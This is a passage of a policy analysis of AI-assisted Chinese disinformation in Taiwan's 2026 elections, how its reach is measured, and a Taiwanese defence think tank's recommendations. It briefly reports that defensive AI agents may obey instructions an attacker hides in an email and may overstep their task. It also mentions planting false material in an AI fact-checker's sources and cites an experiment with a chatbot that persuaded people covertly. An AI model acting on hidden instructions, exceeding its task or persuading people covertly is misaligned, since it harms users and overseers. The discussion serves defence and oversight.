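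Tzeng and others expected AI to remove the clumsy mistakes that used to give Chinese accounts away, so it is a little surprising that the operators still left clues such as simplified characters and rows of numbered usernames. AI may have changed these operations less than its buyers hoped. Or investigators may be finding the careless operators and missing the careful ones, in which case the known record makes Chinese operations look clumsier than they are.

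Meta disputed much of what officials said about Threads. It removed the flagged accounts, many of which its automated systems had already disabled, but said that none had posted about the election and that most had no followers. That conflicts with officials' description of profiles attacking candidates. The 260 accounts that spread videos may have been largely separate from the flagged accounts, or Meta may define an election post narrowly. Outsiders can't settle this without a list of the accounts.

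Doublethink Lab's work after the vote suggests that Meta's picture was incomplete. The lab studied suspected China-linked accounts on Threads, mostly critical of the DPP, and found that posts from just 100 of them had drawn more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026).

Beijing has repeatedly denied interfering in Taiwanese elections, and its Taiwan Affairs Office did not respond to requests for comment on the Threads accounts. The denial is least convincing where China acts openly. Reuters, working with the Taipei research group IORG, found that Chinese state media increasingly amplify Taiwanese critics of the DPP, including influencers and politicians with links to the opposition Kuomintang (KMT). This tactic requires no deepfakes or fake accounts because the critics are real people expressing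 their own views.

### What 2.5 million messages measure

The NSB's message count is most often quoted as proof that the threat is growing. In the first nine months of 2026, the bureau counted more than 2.5 million pieces of disputed or false information from China, up about 48 per cent from 1.69 million in the same months of 2025 (Lee, *Taiwan security agency flags rise in Chinese disinformation ahead of local elections*, 2026). Facebook accounted for nearly 70 per cent of the total, and the share on Threads doubled (三立新聞網, *中共操認知戰介選！國安局示警：「臉書飆近7成、Threads翻倍」成主戰場*, 2026).

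A count like this doesn't measure how many people saw the messages. A thousand fake accounts pasting one comment under a post that nobody opens could add a thousand to the total, while a video that two million people watch could add one. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because an operator can ask a model for 500 versions of the same complaint, which raises the count without necessarily reaching any more readers.

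The increase also may not come entirely from China. The bureau may have better software than it had a year ago, or may have looked harder because an election was coming. The word "disputed" can also cover opinions as well as falsehoods. The rise is large enough that Chinese activity probably grew, but 48 per cent is a weak estimate of how much.

Views are a better measure than message counts, but still a flawed one. Twenty-five million views is more than one for every person in Taiwan, but a view might last only a second, one person might account for fifty of them, and some viewers might be bots or people abroad. Even a real viewer who watches to the end may not be persuaded.

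### Did it change anyone's mind?

The DPP, the main target of the disinformation, had its best local elections since 2014. It won ten of the 22 cities and counties, up from five, and its vote share rose by 6.5 points to 48.04 per cent, against 46.86 per cent for the KMT, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Taiwan's Ruling Party Emerges Stronger From Local Elections* (2026). Local issues largely decided the races. *Making sense of Taiwan's local elections* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, found that China was "barely a topic at all" in the campaign.

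The election results don't show whether the operation worked. The DPP might have won by more without it. Shen, who was attacked hardest in the fakes, lost Taipei by over 100,000 votes, but that is weak evidence of an effect because Shen was challenging a sitting mayor in a KMT stronghold.

INDSR's researchers and many others would reply that votes are the wrong measure, because the campaign aims to spread doubt and division. The available indicators of that are rough, but they don't suggest it succeeded. The Threads accounts urged people to stay at home, yet turnout reached 72 per cent in Taipei and 64 per cent in New Taipei. Lai's approval rating passed 50 per cent, its highest in eighteen months, in a year when the NSB counted more hostile messages than before. The economy, on course to grow by over 13 per cent, surely explains much of his popularity. Still, if the campaign eroded faith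 in the government, other things easily outweighed that effect.

Experiments can separate the effect of a message from other influences. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that covertly argued against 3,160 people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

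The covert chatbot had almost no effect, which counts against Tzeng's picture of slow, hidden influence, because Mei-hua, the fake nurse, would be doing roughly the same thing. One point is close to the gap between the two main parties' vote shares in November, but to gain it, an operator would have to hold weeks of private conversations with a large part of the electorate, and a shift of opinion on one policy would have to turn into votes.

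The open conversation is more worrying because it shows that AI can persuade people when it makes a sustained case, as GoLaxy's personas were meant to do. A propagandist would find it harder to keep people listening, because strangers on Threads are much less willing to do so than participants in an experiment.

These results may not apply directly to Taiwan. Users know that a chatbot is a machine, but a fake nurse passes for a friend, and people may trust a friend's complaints more. The experiment also tested views on only one policy. Someone could keep all their opinions about taxes and still come to believe that every politician lies, which is closer to the effect Wu describes. And the experiment lasted eight weeks, while Tzeng expects trust to erode over years. These differences make the results less certain for Taiwan, but they aren't evidence that the slower kind of influence works.

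Research in Taiwan suggests that AI is mostly aggravating existing quarrels. The Leiden Asia Centre, a Dutch research group, reported in February 2026 that manipulation there drew much of its power from polarisation, social grievances and platforms that reward angry posts. This fits Hung and Hung's theory that a message works best on people who already half expect it. The effect of such manipulation is also very hard to measure, because the people most likely to believe a fake about Lai already disliked him.

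Tzeng worries most about a scenario that no election can test. In the version he described to Domino Theory, a deepfake of the president offering to negotiate with Beijing is released during an attack, and China then cuts Taiwan's electricity and internet so that nobody can correct it. People who normally ignore propaganda might react differently if they could see smoke from the window. In November 2026, Shen could deny the drug video, fact-checkers had weeks to examine it, and voters could look up the answer on their phones. A fake that people believed for only six hours would be nearly useless in a campaign like that, but it could matter a great deal in the first days of a war.

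## What does INDSR recommend, and how does it fit Taiwan's resilience policy?

INDSR has no single plan for countering cognitive warfare. Its researchers put their advice at the end of separate papers, usually in a paragraph or two, and rarely discuss what it would cost or who should carry it out. Most of the advice is sensible, but much of it works only if the public trusts whoever decides what is false or hostile, and people in Taiwan disagree deeply about where the danger comes from.

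### AI fact-checkers

In the May 2026 issue of INDSR's biweekly, Tzeng Yisuo mainly proposes using AI to speed up fact-checking. A language model would look up a suspicious claim in trusted sources and draft a rebuttal with references. Tzeng worries that the model might be biased or that someone might plant false material in its sources. He therefore wants companies or the state to build their own models and databases, and to screen material before a model can retrieve it.

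AI would help most with repeated claims. If 300 accounts post versions of the claim that President Lai holds an American green card, a model can recognise the claim in each and give the same answer within seconds. It would help much less when the claim first appears. A database is unlikely to contain proof that someone has no green card, so the model would probably cite the presidential office's denial, which won't convince anyone who already thinks the office is lying.

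A national model would make it harder for a foreign company or government to tamper with the answers, but it could still be biased. Someone in Taiwan would have to choose the trusted sources, and many KMT voters wouldn't want a DPP government to do it. Tzeng doesn't discuss this problem. It would help if independent groups ran the model and published the list of trusted sources.

In a paper on anti-corruption software in the June 2026 issue of INDSR's biweekly, Tzeng's colleague Huang Cheng-hsun also warns that a system that learns only from cases investigators have solved will miss the same kinds of cases they do. A model trained on the careless accounts that investigators have caught in Taiwan could likewise miss careful ones.

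Tzeng also wants democracies that trust one another to share threat intelligence and data for checking identities, because a government acting alone has little power over suspects and servers abroad. He doesn't say which countries would take part or how they would protect privacy. Fraud may be the best place to start, because scammers and propagandists share tools, and governments could agree much more easily on a list of scam accounts than on a list of propaganda.

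### An early-warning system

In the February 2026 issue of INDSR's biweekly, Chen Chia-sheng and Chang Wu-hua look to the European Union for a model of this kind of sharing. The EU calls the problem foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). In 2015, the year after Russia annexed Crimea, it set up a team to track Russian campaigns, and the team also built a database of cases. Member states can now upload suspected cases to a Rapid Alert System, which warns the others and can pass the cases on to platforms. The EU relies more on exposing methods, tracing operators and teaching people to recognise manipulation than on deleting posts.

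Chen and Chang promise specific policy proposals in their introduction but never list any. They write that Taiwan still handles false claims mostly case by case, which slows its response to campaigns that use many platforms and languages, and that Indo-Pacific democracies have no shared warning system. Their comparison implies that Taiwan should monitor FIMI permanently, under one definition, and help build a regional version of the EU's system.

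The case for permanent monitoring is strong, because correcting false claims one by one would not show whether the same network had spread them all. Chen and Chang mention that 46 false claims circulated during two days of the Chinese exercise in December 2025, and that Taiwan's defence ministry quickly issued corrections.

A regional system would be much harder to build. EU members share laws and institutions, whereas Japan, South Korea, Australia and India don't recognise Taiwan diplomatically, and each would have to consider how Beijing might react. Research groups could probably exchange data more easily than governments.

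The EU defines FIMI by manipulative and coordinated behaviour, so the term can cover a campaign that uses true material and exclude a citizen who is honestly mistaken. Chen and Chang also obscure this distinction by repeatedly calling the EU's cases "fake news", which brings the focus back to whether each claim is true.

### Keeping control of AI defences

Wu Tsung-han's recommendation concerns cyber defence rather than disinformation. In his June 2026 commentary on the speech by the head of GCHQ, he expects defenders to rely increasingly on AI agents that watch a network, spot attacks and respond without waiting for a person. But an agent may obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in an email. It can also misunderstand its task and do a lot of damage very quickly. Wu therefore wants operators to be able to control, audit and reverse what agents do, and he wants people to keep final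 control of sensitive facilities.

Defenders use agents because people are too slow, so an agent that needs approval for every step loses most of its value. One compromise would be to let it isolate a single laptop but require an engineer's approval before it disconnects a hospital. In the same issue, Hsieh Pei-shiue describes a roughly similar framework from Singapore, which limits an agent's powers according to how sensitive the data is and whether the action can be undone, and requires human approval at key points. Even with these limits, personal records can't be recovered if an attacker tricks an agent into sending them out.

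Wu also thinks AI agents could protect ordinary people by comparing sources, flagging suspicious behaviour and prompting extra checks before a payment. The retired teacher might get a warning before sending Mei-hua NT$300,000, but a useful warning about eighteen months of complaints would be much harder to design.

### What Taiwan already does

Taiwan already does some of this work. The Investigation Bureau, which examined the fake recording of Ko Wen-je in 2023, opened a research centre on cognitive warfare in 2024. Several civic groups check facts, including Cofacts, whose users forward suspicious messages to a chatbot and receive any replies that volunteers have already written. Tzeng's AI checker would mainly speed up this kind of work. It might also be more credible if civic groups like these ran it, because they aren't part of the government.

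Taiwan's 2024 anti-fraud law requires large advertising platforms to verify their advertisers and remove fraudulent adverts when the authorities notify them. According to Tzeng, Google took down more than 3,300 web addresses in Taiwan in the year to June 2025 for breaking its own anti-fraud policies. Removal suits fraud fairly well because fraud usually involves a false identity, a payment and a victim, while political posts often involve none of these.

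The digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, told legislators in April 2026 that AI-generated videos would have to carry labels. If a video couldn't be labelled, checkers would examine its content, and the ministry would ask the platform to remove it if it was false or fraudulent. Labels will do little to stop hostile operators, who have no reason to use them, and may make an unlabelled fake look more genuine. They also don't help much with mockery, such as a fake showing President Lai working at McDonald's, because viewers already know it isn't real.

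The biggest gap is the lack of a shared record of campaigns. The National Security Bureau counts messages, fact-checkers rebut claims and platforms remove accounts, but outsiders can't match one group's findings with another's. A permanent monitoring system like the one Chen and Chang admire could settle disputes, such as the one between officials and Meta over the Threads accounts, if independent researchers could see the data.

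### Where information fits in the resilience policy

Whole-of-society resilience is Taiwan's policy of preparing the government, the military, businesses and citizens to keep the country running through a disaster or an attack. In June 2024, President Lai announced a committee to oversee the policy, and he chairs it, according to the Office of the President's *Whole-of-Society Defense Resilience Committee*. The Office lists five areas of work: civilian training; strategic supplies; energy and critical infrastructure; medical care and shelters; and information, transport and financial networks.

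"Information" here mostly means communications and cyber security. Cognitive warfare has no area of its own, although Lai named it as one of the threats the policy should address. Some committee members wanted more work on it, according to the minutes of the first meeting, the Office of the President's *總統府全社會防衛韌性委員會第1次委員會議紀錄* (2024). Liu Wen, who leads a civil defence association, asked for more planning on cognitive warfare alongside the work on equipment and buildings. Tseng Po-yu of Doublethink Lab called for FIMI monitoring and early warning with other democracies, about seventeen months before Chen and Chang's paper. Tseng also argued that rebuttals weren't enough, and that ministries should practise their response during Han Kuang, the main annual military exercise.

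In March 2026 Lin Fei-fan, a deputy head of the National Security Council, told the committee that internet outages, disinformation and cognitive warfare would be important parts of that year's tabletop exercise, according to the Office of the President's *總統府全社會防衛韌性委員會第7次委員會議紀錄* (2026). Committee member Tai Chen-yu had asked how officials would counter rumours and get accurate information to each neighbourhood if the internet failed.

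This is close to Tzeng's scenario of a deepfake released just before a wartime blackout. An AI fact-checker would be useless to people who couldn't connect to it, so preparing for this scenario takes resilience planning rather than better detection. Kuo Chia-yu, another member, proposed linking neighbourhoods with cheap, low-power radio equipment, which would probably help more in the first hours of a blackout. People would also need to know in advance which messages to trust.

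Taiwan's resilience policy is still developing. Focus Taiwan's *Lai urges codification of whole-of-society defense responses* (2025) reports that Lai told the Cabinet to write standard procedures for agencies and civilians. 曾于蓁 and 郁瑞麟 of the National Defense University found in *臺灣防衛韌性治理模式的轉型路徑與挑戰* (2026) that the executive still led most of the work and that formal public participation was at an early stage.

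### INDSR's part in the policy

INDSR's chairman, Huoh Shoou-yeh, is one of the committee's four advisers and the institute's clearest link to it. The other advisers named at the start were a Buddhist leader, the head of a supermarket chain and the founder of a chip company. None of the 23 original members came from INDSR.

Huoh's recorded advice is practical and has little to do with the institute's work on AI. At the first meeting, according to the Office of the President, he asked for detailed plans that would reach local communities, more teaching in schools, and a rehearsal of how Taipei's main station would handle a disaster like the one on the Tokyo subway. In March 2026 he said that local officials should master basic procedures so they could improvise in unscripted drills. He didn't mention disinformation either time. He also attended the third meeting, held in Tainan on the day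 of a field drill, according to the Office of the President's *總統府全社會防衛韌性委員會第3次委員會議紀錄* (2025).

INDSR has other contacts with the government. Su Tzu-yun, who heads one of INDSR's divisions, prepared a training course for senior officials on social resilience, with lessons from Ukraine and Israel. Chi Lien-cheng, an executive secretary of the committee, lectured on social resilience at INDSR in July 2025. The minister for relations with China gave the closing speech at INDSR's 2026 Taipei Security Dialogue.

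INDSR is therefore in regular contact with the people who run the policy, but none of this shows that the committee adopted the proposals by Tzeng, Wu, or Chen and Chang. Similar language is weak evidence of influence, because almost everyone who works on defence in Taipei now talks about resilience. For the same reason, the title of the 2026 anthology *The Defense of Taiwan and Resilience* isn't enough to attribute the book to INDSR.

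### A public that disagrees about safety

Lee Kuan-chen's survey, in the June 2026 issue of INDSR's biweekly, shows why a shared response to cognitive warfare will be difficult. National Chengchi University's Election Study Center interviewed 1,169 adults by phone for INDSR in March (margin of error 2.87 percentage points) and asked whether better relations with the United States, Japan and China would each make Taiwan more or less secure. The table gives the percentage who thought better relations would improve security.

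| Group | United States | Japan | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| DPP supporters | 93 | 91 | 28 |
| KMT supporters | 42 | 47 | 74 |
| Taiwan People's Party supporters | 60 | 68 | 72 |
| Neutral | 58 | 59 | 47 |

The margin of error is larger for each party's supporters than for the whole sample, but it could hardly explain the 46-point gap between KMT and DPP supporters on China. Supporters of the Taiwan People's Party, a smaller opposition party, are almost as positive as the KMT's about better ties with China, and much more positive about ties with the United States.

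The survey had no questions about disinformation, so it can't show who believes fakes or whether Chinese propaganda shaped anyone's answer. It also didn't specify what Taiwan would have to give up for better relations. Someone could think that warmer ties would reduce the risk of war and still distrust Beijing completely.

The split matters because Chinese propaganda often repeats opinions that many people in Taiwan already hold. Suppose the government finds a network of fake accounts arguing that Taiwan would be safer if it got on better with China, and announces that this message is part of a Chinese campaign. DPP supporters would probably see the announcement as a useful warning. But three-quarters of KMT supporters agree with the message, and many of them may think the government is calling them dupes. Doubts about the United States raise the same problem because the defence ministry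 treats them as a theme of Chinese cognitive warfare.

Lee recommends that the government explain the purpose of its security policies and keep talking to people with different views. This advice is good but rather general. A more specific lesson is that officials should talk more about the fake accounts than about the opinions they spread, because people who disagree about China may still agree that nobody should run 300 fake Taiwanese profiles from abroad.

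### Labels, takedowns and independence

Critics of the term "cognitive warfare" worry that it makes domestic opponents look like enemy agents. Shih Chien-yu's paper on the *Cold War* films, in the same issue as Lee's survey, explains well how this can happen, although it is about Hong Kong. Shih argues that the films train viewers to see political conflict first in terms of plots and foreign interference, and only later, if at all, in terms of rights and accountability. Journalists, protesters and opposition politicians then start to look like threats. The danger is far smaller in Taiwan because it has competitive elections and independent courts, but officials who constantly talk about cognitive warfare could still encourage the same way of thinking.

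Shih's paper also uses the label broadly. He warns against reducing the films to propaganda run directly by Beijing, because commercial motives and the filmmakers' own choices shaped them. Yet he calls their narrative an upgraded form of cognitive warfare, without any data on how audiences responded. By that standard, a newspaper column could also count as cognitive warfare. Officials would do better to keep the term for cases where they have evidence of state direction or hidden coordination, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Some real operations would then go unlabeled, but that seems better than accusing citizens of serving China because of their opinions.

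In 2022 Taiwan's communications regulator shelved a draft law that would have let agencies ask courts to restrict online content, after a public outcry about censorship. A ministry's request to a platform could also restrict content, but without a judge's review. Leaving everything online hurts people too, as the fake drug video of Puma Shen did. The government can reasonably seek the removal of fraud and realistic impersonations while leaving satire and opinion alone. Wu's demand that AI systems be auditable and reversible would also be a good rule for removals, if it required posts wrongly removed before an election to be restored before the vote.

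INDSR depends on state funding and may be too close to the government to judge these questions independently. According to INDSR, Huoh is also a strategic adviser to the presidential office, and Chen Ming-chi, the institute's chief executive in 2024, was previously a senior adviser at the National Security Council.

INDSR's researchers criticise how the government responds to the threat, sometimes quite bluntly, but they seem much less inclined to ask whether it measures the threat correctly. In the May 2026 issue of INDSR's biweekly, Lai Ta-wen writes that the army has issued the screens for its new battlefield software mainly to certain officers, so other soldiers have to crowd around them to see the map. Chen and Chang also criticise Taiwan's case-by-case approach to disinformation. Yet they cite the National Security Bureau's totals of disputed messages as evidence that Chinese manipulation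 is growing rapidly, without asking how the bureau counts. Those totals rose about 7 per cent, from 2.159 million in 2024 to 2.314 million in 2025.

Lee's survey is a better model. A university centre did the interviews, Lee published the method and the party breakdown, and the results weaken any claim that the public agrees about China. INDSR could study disinformation the same way, by paying outside researchers to test the bureau's counts and publishing whatever they find.
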